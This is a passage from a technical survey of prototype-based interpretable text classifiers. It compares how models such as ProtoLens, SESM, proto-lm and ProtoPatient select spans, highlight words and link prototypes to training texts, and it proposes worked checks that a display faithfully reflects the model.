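In an earlier version of the paper, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), a mask takes the place of the plain cut. It gives each position x a value between 0 and 1:

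m(x) = min(max((R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, 0), 1)

R sets how gradually the mask fades at the edges. With a centre of 12, a width of 2 and R = 2, positions 10 to 14 have a value of 1, positions 9 and 15 have 0.5, and all positions farther out have 0. The model multiplies the input by these values before encoding it.

Soft edges suit gradient descent because moving the centre slightly changes the mask slightly, whereas a span with hard edges changes only when a whole word enters or leaves. However, a display must either include a word or leave it out. If the user sees only positions 10 to 14, the words at 9 and 15 still have an influence that the user can't see, and one of them could be "not". The 2025 version avoids this by using a plain span.

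#### A film review and its spans

One of Wei and Zhu's examples is a favourable review of a crime comedy. The table shows the three most similar prototypes, each with one of its training sentences. The last column gives the similarity multiplied by the weight.

| Span from the review | Training sentence shown for the prototype | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly entertaining flick | I thought the whole film was decent and interesting. | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
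| crime comedy that's often very funny | Some of the comedy parts are really funny. | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| some great actors playing these characters | The acting by all of these actors is very good. | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |

This is easier to follow than comparing two complete reviews because each span has a clear counterpart. The products may not be the exact contributions, since the model also rescales the similarities before applying the weights.

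A negative review in the same paper gives less convincing matches. The span "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" has a similarity of 0.676 to a prototype with a weight of −0.809. One of the prototype's sentences is "I had to force myself to sit through it." Without that sentence beside it, the span could just as well come from someone who enjoyed the film.

Another span from this review, "there was no character development", matches a prototype whose sentences call films incoherent, slow, predictable and boring but never mention characters. Wei and Zhu nevertheless describe the prototype as capturing disappointment with the lack of character development. That description comes from the input span, and users may make the same mistake when they see the span and the prototype side by side.

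The model also selects a span for every prototype, even if nothing in the text resembles that prototype. In a review of a film about the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, it selects "is a story of injustice, struggle" for a prototype that represents praise for stunning, absorbing stories. The two have little in common except the word "story". The similarity is only 0.319, so the match contributes little, but it is still the second of the three matches displayed. A minimum similarity for displayed spans would remove such cases.

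#### Moving prototypes towards three sentences

ProtoLens links its prototypes to training sentences through a procedure that Wei and Zhu call alignment. They encode all the training sentences and group them with k-means. The 50 sentences nearest to the centre of each group become candidates for display. During training, the model finds the three candidates most similar to a prototype, averages their embeddings and moves the prototype towards the average.

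A threshold τ limits how far a prototype moves toward the average. A prototype much farther from the average than τ moves by about τ, and one well within that distance moves all the way to the average. The formula blends the two cases smoothly.

The average of the nearest texts' embeddings is usually not the embedding of any text. In the two-dimensional example, the three nearest reviews are "the waiter was rude", "good food but slow service" and "bad food and slow service". Their embeddings average to (0, −0.73), which is 0.27 from the waiter review and 0.61 from each of the others. Aligning the prototype with this average moves it to another point between the texts. The display must show all three sentences because none of them has the same embedding as the prototype.

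Showing the three together has a mathematical advantage. If their embeddings have length 1 and the prototype lies exactly at their average, then

similarity to prototype = mean similarity to the three sentences ÷ length of the average

The average of the three embeddings has a length below 1 unless they are identical, so the prototype's score is higher than the mean score of the displayed sentences when those scores are positive. If every pair of sentences has a cosine similarity of 0.6, the average has a length of 0.86, and a prototype similarity of 0.71 corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.61 for the displayed sentences. The relation no longer holds exactly if training continues after the last alignment.

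Alignment improved accuracy in ProtoLens, whereas overwriting the vectors in Proto-Trex reduced it, possibly because ProtoLens moves its prototypes gradually and the rest of the model can adapt. The table shows accuracy with and without alignment, as well as the accuracy of two versions of ProtoryNet and an ordinary classifier that uses MPNet, the encoder in ProtoLens.

| Reviews | ProtoLens | ProtoLens without alignment | MPNet classifier | ProtoryNet, fixed encoder | ProtoryNet, trained encoder |
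|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.3% | 88.6% | 84.6% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| Amazon | 93.7% | 92.7% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Yelp | 96.2% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Hotels | 96.3% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Steam | 93.1% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beats every model in their comparison. Their figures for ProtoryNet are identical to those Hong and colleagues published for the version with a fixed encoder. The comparison omits the stronger version, which trains the encoder. That version beats ProtoLens on IMDb, matches it on Yelp and does worse on the other three datasets. These results show that a classifier can use short spans without losing accuracy, but not that spans work better than sentences.

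Accuracy also doesn't show whether the displayed sentences are the right ones. The 2024 paper lists 30 training sentences for the model trained on Amazon product reviews, but all of them read like reviews of restaurants or bars, with comments on the decor, the drinks and the wait for a table. They may have come from the wrong dataset, an error that would not affect the model's predictions.

### What a phrase leaves out

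Negation is the most serious omission. If a review says "hardly a highly entertaining flick" and the chosen span contains only the last three words, ProtoLens encodes only those words and treats them as praise, just as it would in a favourable review. The prediction may be wrong, but the display shows why. If a model instead takes token embeddings from the full sentence, those embeddings may reflect "hardly" and lead to a correct prediction, even though the display shows the same three words. The builder can fix this second model's display by showing more of the sentence, but ProtoLens has to encode a longer span.

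Cutting a text down to a phrase can also remove the target of an opinion. "The place next door has terrible service, so we always come here" recommends the restaurant under review, but "terrible service" alone looks like a complaint about it. Deleting words from the middle of a text can also attach an opinion to a new target. Deleting "food but slow" from "good food but slow service" leaves "good service", which praises what the customer criticised. Showing the deleted words in grey, or at least marking the gap, shows the user that "good" and "service" were not next to each other in the original.

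The context a phrase needs is sometimes too far away for a slightly wider span to include. Wei and Zhu print a review that recommends a film to anyone who wants to see its star dodge flames a dozen times. The sentence ends with "this movie is for you", which would look like praise on its own. The condition that makes it sarcastic comes more than ten words earlier, and the reviewer calls the acting awful two sentences later.

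A builder can look for phrases that misrepresent their sentences by encoding each displayed phrase and its full sentence, then comparing how similar each is to the prototype. If "terrible service" has a similarity of 0.8 but its full sentence, which is about the place next door, has 0.3, the phrase is a poor summary of the sentence. The display can then show the whole sentence with the phrase marked. For a model that encodes only phrases, a large difference is also a reason to check the prediction.

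## Marking the words that matter with masks and highlighting

A display can also show the whole text and mark the words that matter, which avoids the gaps and broken phrases that shortening creates. The marks look much the same in every system, but programs calculate them differently, and an unmarked word may have had a lot of influence or none.

| Source of the marks | What happens to an unmarked word |
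|---|---|
| Mask applied before encoding | The encoder never receives it, so it cannot change the resulting vector |
| Attention weights that combine token embeddings | Its own embedding counts for little, but it can still change its neighbours' embeddings |
| Scores computed after the prediction | It took full part in the prediction, and a separate calculation rated its influence as low |

Suppose the text is "service not good" and the screen marks only "good". As with phrases, a mask hides "not" from the encoder. With attention weights, the embedding of "good" can still reflect "not". If the marks show scores computed afterwards, the low score for "not" is an estimate and may be wrong.

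### Masks applied before encoding

SESM, the model in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, makes several masked copies of the input and encodes each one separately:

1. Several components called heads score the tokens. Each head compares all pairs of tokens and condenses the results into one number per token.
2. The head turns each number into 0 (drop) or 1 (keep). A standard workaround called the Gumbel-sigmoid makes this all-or-nothing choice trainable.
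3. The encoder processes each head's kept tokens and produces one vector per head.
4. Another network processes the full text and gives each of these vectors a weight of zero or more.
5. The model adds up the weighted vectors and predicts the class from the sum.

For "good food but slow service", one SESM head might keep "good food" and another "slow service". The kept tokens don't have to be adjacent. Each head should pick out the same concept in every text, so users can compare the words it kept in the input with those it kept in training texts. SESM has no learned prototype vectors to compare the input with.

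Three penalties during training push the heads towards this behaviour. The diversity penalty applies when two heads choose nearly the same words. For masks s₁ and s₂ made of zeros and ones, it is

max(0, 2 − ‖s₁ − s₂‖²)

The squared distance between two such masks is the number of tokens on which they differ, so the penalty disappears once they differ on two tokens. In a 20-word review, two heads could agree on 18 words and incur no penalty, so the penalty is a weak guarantee of variety.

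The stability penalty compares the vectors that one head produces for different texts and grows as their cosine similarity falls. It keeps each head tied to one concept, but it can conflict with classification because it also pulls the vectors for "slow service" and "quick service" together.

The locality penalty is the sum of the shares of tokens that each head keeps. If three heads keep two, three and five words of a ten-word review, the penalty is 1.0. Zhang, Gao and Ma added it because some heads had kept the whole text while others kept nothing.

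The SESM paper compares its model with other classifiers on short Yelp reviews and on SNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of these classifiers, SelfExplain, explains its predictions with phrases from a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The "drop" columns show how many percentage points the predicted class loses, on average, as the most important parts or prototypes are removed one after another.

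| Model | Yelp accuracy (2 classes) | Yelp drop | SNLI accuracy | SNLI drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.7% | – | 81.0% | – |
| ProSeNet | 95.7% | 37.5 | 74.1% | 20.8 |
| SelfExplain | 95.1% | 37.9 | 72.8% | 28.7 |
| SESM | 94.9% | 48.0 | 80.3% | 41.2 |

SESM's accuracy is less than one point below the convolutional network's on both tasks, and removing its parts changes the prediction more than removing ProSeNet's prototypes does. The test removes whole parts, so it cannot show whether every word in a part was necessary. The changes are also only roughly comparable because the models divide their evidence into different units.

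In a small test that used heartbeat recordings instead of text, three people with no training in reading them classified 54.3% correctly without help, 61.0% with ProSeNet's prototypes and 69.1% with the parts SESM selected.

In Zhang, Gao and Ma's model, discarded words don't affect the vector for each part, but they can still affect the mask and the part's weight, which both come from the full text. Their claim that selection completely eliminates the effect of discarded elements is therefore true only of the vectors. In "service not good", a head might keep "service good" while the "not" lowers that part's weight. The user would then see a low weight but not the word that lowered it.

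SESM can select its parts, make predictions and mark the input without storing any raw training data. The SESM paper describes this as a possible step towards compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But to explain what a head represents, the paper shows the parts of the training texts that activate it most strongly. A builder who wants users to be able to compare the input with earlier cases has to keep at least those snippets.

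### Attention weights and a three-token example

Proto-lm, the model by Xie and colleagues, encodes the complete text and then weights its tokens. If hₜ is the contextual embedding of token t, the calculation is

score: sₜ = w · tanh(Ahₜ + b)

attention weight: αₜ = exp(sₜ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

text embedding: S = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Training sets A, b and w. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The second line is softmax, so the weights add up to 1. The display colours tokens with larger weights more strongly.

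For "service not good", suppose the embeddings have a single number, which is negative for bad service and positive for good service.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| service | 1 | 0.24 | −0.4 |
| not | 0 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
| good | 2 | 0.67 | −0.8 |

The text embedding is −0.65, which indicates a clear complaint. The strongest colour falls on "good", whose embedding is negative because the encoder processed it together with "not". The weakest colour falls on "not", so the highlighting can look like a mistake.

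The word "not" gets 9% of the attention, and the effect of removing it depends on when it is removed. If the model encodes all three tokens and then leaves "not" out of the average, the text embedding hardly changes, from −0.65 to −0.69, and the text still counts as a complaint. If a builder deletes the word before encoding, the embeddings of "service" and "good" might become 0.5 and 0.9. With the same scores as before, the text embedding is then 0.79, which counts as praise.

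Proto-lm also calculates only one set of weights per text, so the colours on an input are the same whether the user compares it with a prototype about food or one about service. Xie and colleagues use the same method to colour the training text attached to each prototype. They test their explanations by removing prototypes, which doesn't measure how much the coloured words matter.

### Separate highlights for each diagnosis

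*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou et al., 2022) presents ProtoPatient, a model that uses a hospital admission note to predict which of 1,266 diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. The model calculates separate attention weights for each diagnosis. Patients have 11 diagnoses on average, so a single highlight for the whole note would mix the signs of many conditions.

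Each diagnosis has an attention vector and a prototype vector. The model multiplies each token embedding by the attention vector, converts the results into weights with softmax and uses them to average the token embeddings. It then measures the distance d from this average to the prototype vector and converts it into a score with 1 ÷ (1 + exp(d)). Even a perfect match (d = 0) scores only 0.5, so the scores rank patients by risk and are not probabilities.

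To show similar patients, van Aken and colleagues find the training notes closest to the prototype vector, using the version of each note weighted for that diagnosis. This is display-only projection. They can also show the most distant notes with the same diagnosis as examples of unusual cases.

They trained and tested the model on 48,745 notes from an intensive care unit in Massachusetts. Their main measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a patient with a diagnosis above one without it, averaged over all diagnoses.

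| Model | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Prototypes without attention | 81.9% |
| PubMedBERT, the same encoder with an ordinary classifier | 83.5% |
| PubMedBERT with attention per diagnosis and smaller vectors | 84.7% |
| ProtoPatient | 86.9% |

The size of the vectors matters as much as the prototypes. ProtoPatient compresses its embeddings from 768 numbers to 256, and without this step it scores 83.6%, about the same as the ordinary classifier. On notes from a different collection, with five diagnoses and no further training, ProtoPatient scores 87.4%, compared with 82.1% for PubMedBERT.

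Van Aken and colleagues tested ProtoPatient's highlights by masking the most strongly weighted tokens in steps of 10%. If the highlighted words matter, performance should fall quickly. For sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia, it fell faster than when they masked the words ranked highest by four methods that score words after the prediction, including LIME. However, they applied those four methods to PubMedBERT, not ProtoPatient, so part of the difference may come from the models. A model that relies on fewer words will lose performance faster when those words are masked.

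Two doctors also examined the output for 20 patients, covering 203 diagnoses. They judged the highlights mostly relevant for 150 diagnoses, partly relevant for 25 and hardly relevant for 28. In those 28, the highlighted tokens often included stop words or punctuation. Of the 23 similar patients they rated, 21 showed typical signs of the diagnosis and 17 were helpful for the decision.

The highlights often looked relevant even when the prediction was wrong. The doctors found them mostly relevant for 78 of 88 diagnoses that the model predicted correctly and for 50 of 71 that it predicted wrongly. A note can contain real signs of a condition that the patient turns out not to have. Users who take a convincing highlight as confirmation would accept many of these errors.

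### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they would expect of an explanation, mostly using bidirectional LSTM encoders.

They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and a gradient-based measure was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately. This supports the explanation in the three-token example that attention weights describe words better when no context has entered their embeddings.

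Jain and Wallace then changed only the model's attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but different weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review usually changed the output by less than 0.01. Similar alternatives existed for many texts, though rarely for patients the model correctly identified as diabetic, for whom a few words provide most of the evidence.

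Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained component calculates the attention weights, so they cannot be set freely for each text. They argued that a fair test therefore has to train a complete alternative model, and that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

One way to check whether a model needs attention is to give all words equal weight. In one study, this lowered a news classifier's F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, but on diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A builder can run this test easily, and if equal weights work just as well, users learn little from seeing the learned ones highlighted.

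Next, they gave the attention weights from an LSTM to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The researchers compared these weights with those from an "adversary", a second LSTM trained to make the same predictions with very different attention.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes (F1) | Short film comments (F1) | IMDb (F1) |
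|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain real information about which words matter. On a fourth task, classifying types of anaemia, the adversary's weights worked equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that adversaries can make accurate predictions, and they advise against treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction.

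The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Attention weights can point to useful words, but they do not prove that the model relied on those words or ignored the others. Neither paper tested how attention weights affect prototype displays. Different weights could leave the predicted class unchanged but move the text embedding closer to other prototypes, so the user would see different examples.

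Later work gives little reason to rely more on attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments that removed individual attention heads. The heads with the highest average weights were not always the most important, and some with lower weights were essential for unusual inputs. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures. Attention explanations still failed to build trust and reliance.

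### Scores computed after the prediction

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to rate words when researchers have designed other methods for that purpose. The simplest is to delete one word at a time and measure the change. In a prototype classifier, the builder can measure the change in similarity to one prototype. This gives every match its own highlight, which proto-lm's attention cannot do. In the three-token example, it would also show the importance of "not". A 200-word text needs 201 runs of the encoder, one for the original and one for each deleted word.

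Deleting words can leave fragments such as "service not", which nobody would write as a sentence, and the encoder may respond to them arbitrarily. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the changes be of a kind the model encountered in training. A builder can meet the second condition by deleting random words from the training texts, so that the encoder learns to handle incomplete sentences.

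For transformers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard alternatives that need no deletions. One of them, attention rollout, tracks attention through all the encoder's layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with a matrix that assigns every token to itself, then multiplies the results together. Suppose the final weights are 0.67 on "good" and 0.09 on "not", and the encoder has one layer, in which "good" gives 0.6 of its attention to "not". Rollout halves the 0.6 to 0.3 and moves 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20 of the final weight from "good" to "not".

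Rollout uses only attention weights, although a transformer's feed-forward layers also transform each token. Relevance propagation accounts for both attention and feed-forward layers. It distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, so that the shares at every layer add up to that score.

### Which words made two texts similar

Highlighting the input and the prototype's text separately does not show why they matched, because similarity depends on combinations of words from both texts. The user has to guess the combinations. ProtoPatient's published example prints phrases from two notes side by side, such as "patient was confused" and "patient was disoriented", which can lead users to guess that the model matched one phrase to the other. The model calculates a single distance between a weighted average of the whole note and a prototype vector, without comparing the phrases.

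A small example shows how misleading the guess can be. The input is "tasty but slow" and the training text is "delicious and friendly". Suppose we leave out "but" and "and", and embed the other words in a two-dimensional space for food and service. "Tasty" and "delicious" are both at (1, 0), "slow" is at (0, −0.5) and "friendly" is at (0, 0.5). Attention gives "slow" and "friendly" weights of 0.6 each, and "tasty" and "delicious" weights of 0.4 each.

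The text embeddings are then (0.4, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.3). If the model uses the dot product, their similarity is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.07. This total splits exactly into contributions from pairs of words. Each contribution is the product of the two words' attention weights and the dot product of their token embeddings.

| | delicious | friendly |
|---|---|---|
| tasty | +0.16 | 0 |
| slow | 0 | −0.09 |

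The strongest highlights are on "slow" and "friendly", but that pair makes the texts less similar. The match comes entirely from "tasty" and "delicious", which have weaker highlights.

This table assigns credit to contextual token embeddings, so it has the same problem with "not" as the attention weights. BiLRP, which extends relevance propagation to similarity scores, traces the credit back to the input words. It splits each number in each text's embedding among that text's words, then multiplies the shares from the two texts.

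In an embedding with only one number, as before, "service not good" has the value −0.65, and the method might assign −0.05 of this to "service", −0.90 to "not" and +0.30 to "good". "Slow service" has −0.70, with −0.60 assigned to "slow" and −0.10 to "service". The pair "not" and "slow" then contributes 0.54 to the similarity, while "good" and "slow" contribute −0.18. The other four pairs add 0.095, and the total is 0.455, which equals −0.65 × −0.70. The display can draw a line between "not" and "slow", the pair that adds most to the similarity.

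*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) addresses the same problem for models that apply one encoder to both texts. It measures each text from a neutral reference, a sequence of padding tokens of the same length. For the pair scores to account for the whole similarity, the similarity between the reference and any text must be zero. The method ensures this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every text's embedding. It also replaces cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of zeros.

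These adjustments can change the score being explained. If the reference in the food example has the embedding (0.1, 0.1), the shifted texts are at (0.3, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), and their dot product is 0.01 instead of 0.07. The original cosine similarity is 0.28. The classifier itself should therefore use the adjusted similarity, or the pair scores will describe a number that it never used.

Many prototype classifiers use distances, which the table of pairs only partly explains. The squared distance between two texts also depends on the length of each vector. In the example, the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.36, and the table accounts only for the last term.

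The other difficulty arises with display-only projection, because the prototype vector is not the embedding of the displayed text. Suppose the prototype vector is at (0.5, 0.1), a residual distance of 0.22 from "delicious and friendly", and its dot product with the input is 0.17. Pairs of words explain 0.07 of this. The remaining 0.10 comes from the gap between the prototype vector and the text's embedding, so there are no words to highlight for it. Projection that replaces the prototype vector with the text's embedding removes this gap.

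Long texts also produce too many pairs to display. Two 20-word reviews have 400 pairs, and two 512-token notes have more than 262,000. Showing only the pairs with the largest contributions is practical, but it can hide many small contributions or a large negative one, so the display should also show how much of the total those pairs cover.

#### Models that compare tokens directly

Builders can avoid attribution by choosing a similarity score that is already a sum over token pairs. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), a study of how models recognise authors, describes one such method, called late interaction. This method keeps all the token embeddings instead of averaging them, finds the most similar token in the other text for each token in one text, and adds up these similarities. The display can then show the pairs the model used, with their exact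 scores.

In the food example, "tasty" matches "delicious" with a cosine similarity of 1. "Slow" has a similarity of 0 to "delicious" and −1 to "friendly", so it matches "delicious" and adds 0 to the score. The total is 1, which doesn't reflect the contradiction between slow and friendly service. The token embeddings also still contain context. A variant averages groups of neighbouring tokens before matching, so it would display pairs of phrases.

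### Keyword lists and names

Highlights explain one text at a time. A builder can describe a prototype more generally by collecting the words it weights most heavily across many texts. Van Aken and colleagues list the 15 words with the highest attention for each of three diagnoses. The list for sepsis includes "hypotension", "fever" and "lactate", and doctors linked nearly all the words on the three lists to the matching diagnosis.

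The lists also include "sepsis" and "pneumonia" themselves, so the model evidently gives high weight to notes in which a doctor has already named the condition. This is useful for a reviewer to know and hard to notice in a single patient's note. But a list leaves out the surrounding note that a reader needs to interpret an ambiguous term. "SBP" on the sepsis list, for example, can stand for systolic blood pressure or for an abdominal infection.

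A builder can also choose keywords before training. In one version of ProtoPatient, each attention vector starts from 5 to 10 words characteristic of its diagnosis by TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in one document but rare in others. This raised ROC AUC from 86.9% to 87.9%, with the largest gains for very rare diagnoses, but lowered another measure that gives more weight to false alarms from 21.2% to 17.9%. Training then changes the attention vectors, so the starting keywords don't reliably describe the finished model.

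Yordanov and colleagues use similar lists to name the prototypes in their language model, the Prototype Transformer. The model has 12 layers with 32 prototypes each. Every prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and tokens more similar to the prototype write more to that channel. To find out what a prototype represents, the researchers run the model on web pages and collect the ten passages that activate it most, along with the most active tokens in each. From such passages they identified a "female" prototype, which responds to words such as "women" and "girls".

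In a systematic test, the language model GPT-5.1 received the lists, named the main theme and rated each prototype from 1 to 10. The test was repeated for an ordinary transformer and for random groups of ten passages. One comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate a model's internal vectors into simpler features.

| Source of the passages | Clarity of the theme | Passages with the main theme | Number of themes |
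|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Transformer | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder (best version) | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Random passages | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The prototypes score far above random passages and slightly above the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.1 found a "main theme" in about four of ten unrelated passages, so a low score is weak evidence of a shared theme. One prototype, which it named "educational or expository texts", also scored only 4, so its name is not very informative. Another prototype's theme is negative contractions such as "don't" and "can't", which appear in all ten passages.

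These ratings show that a name fits the passages that activate a prototype. To test whether the prototype affects what the model writes, Yordanov and colleagues blocked its channel. In a sentence about inequalities in sport, blocking the "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative fall of 16.6%. This was the sentence that activated the prototype most strongly. In four other sentences, the effect ranged from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 3.5%, and blocking an unrelated prototype changed the probability by up to 2.3%.

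The evidence is stronger for a "New Zealand" prototype than for a COVID-19 one. Blocking the "New Zealand" prototype lowered the probability of "Zealand" by 10% on average over four sentences and by 21.5% in one of them. The researchers trained the model three times and found a COVID-19 prototype each time, but blocking it sometimes made "COVID" more likely, by 27% in one sentence about hospitals.

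There is therefore better evidence that a name like "woman" describes the text that activates a prototype than that it describes what the prototype does to the output. Yordanov and colleagues recommend treating the labels as approximations, because some prototypes respond to several unrelated themes.

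## Checking that a display matches the model

A reviewer who has the encoder, the prototype vectors, the last layer's weights and the training texts can test a display without retraining the model. The six checks below suit classifiers that add up contributions from prototypes, such as ProSeNet, proto-lm and Proto-Trex. For image classifiers, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) offers a code library with 22 metrics for assessing prototype models.

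All six checks use the same constructed example, which extends the earlier two-dimensional one. The encoder's first number represents the reviewer's opinion of the food, and its second represents their opinion of the service. The classifier has eight prototypes and uses ProSeNet's similarity formula with display-only projection. A user enters "tasty soup but slow staff", which the encoder places at (0.4, −0.5), and the model predicts "negative". The first prototype on the screen is "the waiter was rude", with a similarity of 0.91, and the display colours "tasty" and "slow" in the input.

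### Report the residual distance

The reviewer encodes the displayed text and measures its residual distance from the prototype vector. "The waiter was rude" encodes to (0, −1) and the prototype vector is again at (0.10, −0.52), so the distance is 0.49.

No single distance threshold suits every model, because encoders spread their embeddings over different ranges. A practical test is whether the displayed text is closer to the prototype vector than the inputs that the prototype helps to classify. The example fails this test because the input is only 0.30 from the vector and the displayed text is farther away. The reviewer can also convert the displayed text's distance to the similarity scale that users see. The displayed text has a similarity of 0.79 to its own prototype, while an exact display would score 1.

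If projection replaces each prototype with the embedding of a training text, the prototype and the embedding of its displayed text should differ only by rounding error. A larger distance points to a mistake, such as training the encoder after the last projection or displaying only part of the text.

### Compare the text's scores with the prototype's

The reviewer then checks whether the residual distance matters for real inputs. They take texts that the model did not train on and calculate each one's similarity to the prototype vector and to the embedding of the displayed text.

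| Input | Embedding | Similarity to the prototype | Similarity to "the waiter was rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty soup but slow staff | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| the host insulted us | (0.0, −0.9) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| cold soup and slow staff | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| friendly staff | (0.0, 0.7) | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The display fails this check if the two columns rank the inputs differently. Here the prototype's score is highest for the soup review, but the displayed text is most similar to the insult. The display would pass if the scores in one column were all lower by the same factor, because the ranking would be the same.

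With a few hundred inputs, Kendall's τ can summarise the agreement between the two rankings. It is 0.67 in this table because one of the six pairs of inputs is in the wrong order. The reviewer should also read the inputs with the largest gaps, since they show what the displayed text misses.

### Read the ten nearest training texts

The reviewer then lists the ten training texts nearest to the prototype vector and looks for a common theme. Suppose the restaurant classifier's training data contain these reviews:

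| Training text | Distance from the prototype vector |
|---|---|
| the waiter was rude | 0.49 |
| good food but slow service | 0.51 |
| lovely pasta but an hour's wait | 0.53 |
| nice curry, endless wait | 0.55 |
| decent burger but our drinks took forty minutes | 0.57 |
| cold chips after a long wait | 0.57 |
| great pizza but slow at lunch | 0.60 |
| bland soup and the manager shouted at us | 0.62 |
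| tasteless rice and slow waiters | 0.63 |
| bad food and slow service | 0.70 |

Eight of the ten complain about slow service and two about rudeness. Five praise the food, four criticise it and one does not mention it, so the food is not part of the theme. The prototype represents slow service, but the display shows one of the two complaints about rudeness.

Every text about slow service also gives an opinion of the food, so showing only one could mislead users about what the prototype represents. Showing "good food but slow service" and "bad food and slow service" together is better, because the midpoint of their embeddings is only 0.13 from the prototype vector and users can see that the reviews agree only about the service.

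If the ten texts have no common theme, no text shown to users will make the prototype clear. Ming and colleagues deleted such prototypes from ProSeNet. Because people readily find themes in unrelated texts, the reviewer should also read ten random training texts, ideally without knowing which ten are random.

### Count the duplicates

Counting duplicates means comparing the number of prototypes with the number of different texts on display. The constructed classifier has eight prototypes but only seven different texts, because the second line on the user's screen repeats "the waiter was rude", with a similarity of 0.67.

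The second prototype vector is at (−0.05, −0.95), only 0.07 from "the waiter was rude", so that text describes it well. The reviewer should use this text only for the second prototype and describe the first with its two reviews about slow service.

Counting prototypes with identical texts misses those that have different texts but behave alike. To find these, Ming and colleagues plotted the similarity of 100 prototypes to a set of test reviews, with one row per prototype. When they trained ProSeNet without its penalty on close prototypes, most rows had nearly the same pattern. A reviewer can look for such rows by correlating the similarity scores of every pair of prototypes.

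### Delete the marked words

If the display marks words in the input, the reviewer deletes them, encodes the rest and measures the change in similarity to the prototype. Deleting the same number of unmarked words provides a comparison. Suppose the encoder gives these results:

| Deleted words | Remaining text | Embedding | Similarity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | tasty soup but slow staff | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.91 | – |
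| tasty, slow (both marked) | soup but staff | (0.0, 0.0) | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| soup, staff (both unmarked) | tasty but slow | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| slow | tasty soup but staff | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| tasty | soup but slow staff | (0.0, −0.6) | 0.98 | +0.07 |

The marks would fail if deleting the marked words changed the similarity no more than deleting other words. The marked words, "slow" and "tasty", pass when deleted together. Deleting them one at a time shows that "slow" raises the similarity and "tasty" lowers it, but the display gives both the same colour. It needs a second colour for words that lower the similarity.

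Replacing a word avoids the odd fragments that deletion leaves. If "tasty soup but quick staff" is at (0.4, 0.5), its similarity is 0.32, which confirms that the prototype responds to slowness. Neither deletion nor replacement shows which word in the displayed text "slow" matched. Finding that word requires token-pair attribution.

Friedrich and colleagues ran a related test on film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the label. When they deleted those words, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.22 in the SBERT version of Proto-Trex and 0.12 in the GPT-2 version. When they kept only those words, the probability rose by 0.08 in the SBERT version and fell by 0.02 in the GPT-2 version. The classifiers therefore use many of the words that people consider important. To check a display, a reviewer would have to repeat the test with the words that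 the display marks.

### Add up the contributions left out of the display

The last check covers the whole prediction. The reviewer calculates how much each prototype contributes to each class, then compares the total contribution of the prototypes on the screen with the total contribution of those left out. The constructed display shows only the two most similar prototypes.

| Displayed text | On screen | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
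|---|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter was rude (first) | yes | 0.91 | 1.2 | 1.10 to negative |
| the waiter was rude (second) | yes | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.00 to negative |
| delicious food | no | 0.61 | 2.0 | 1.21 to positive |
| great food, fair prices | no | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.57 to positive |
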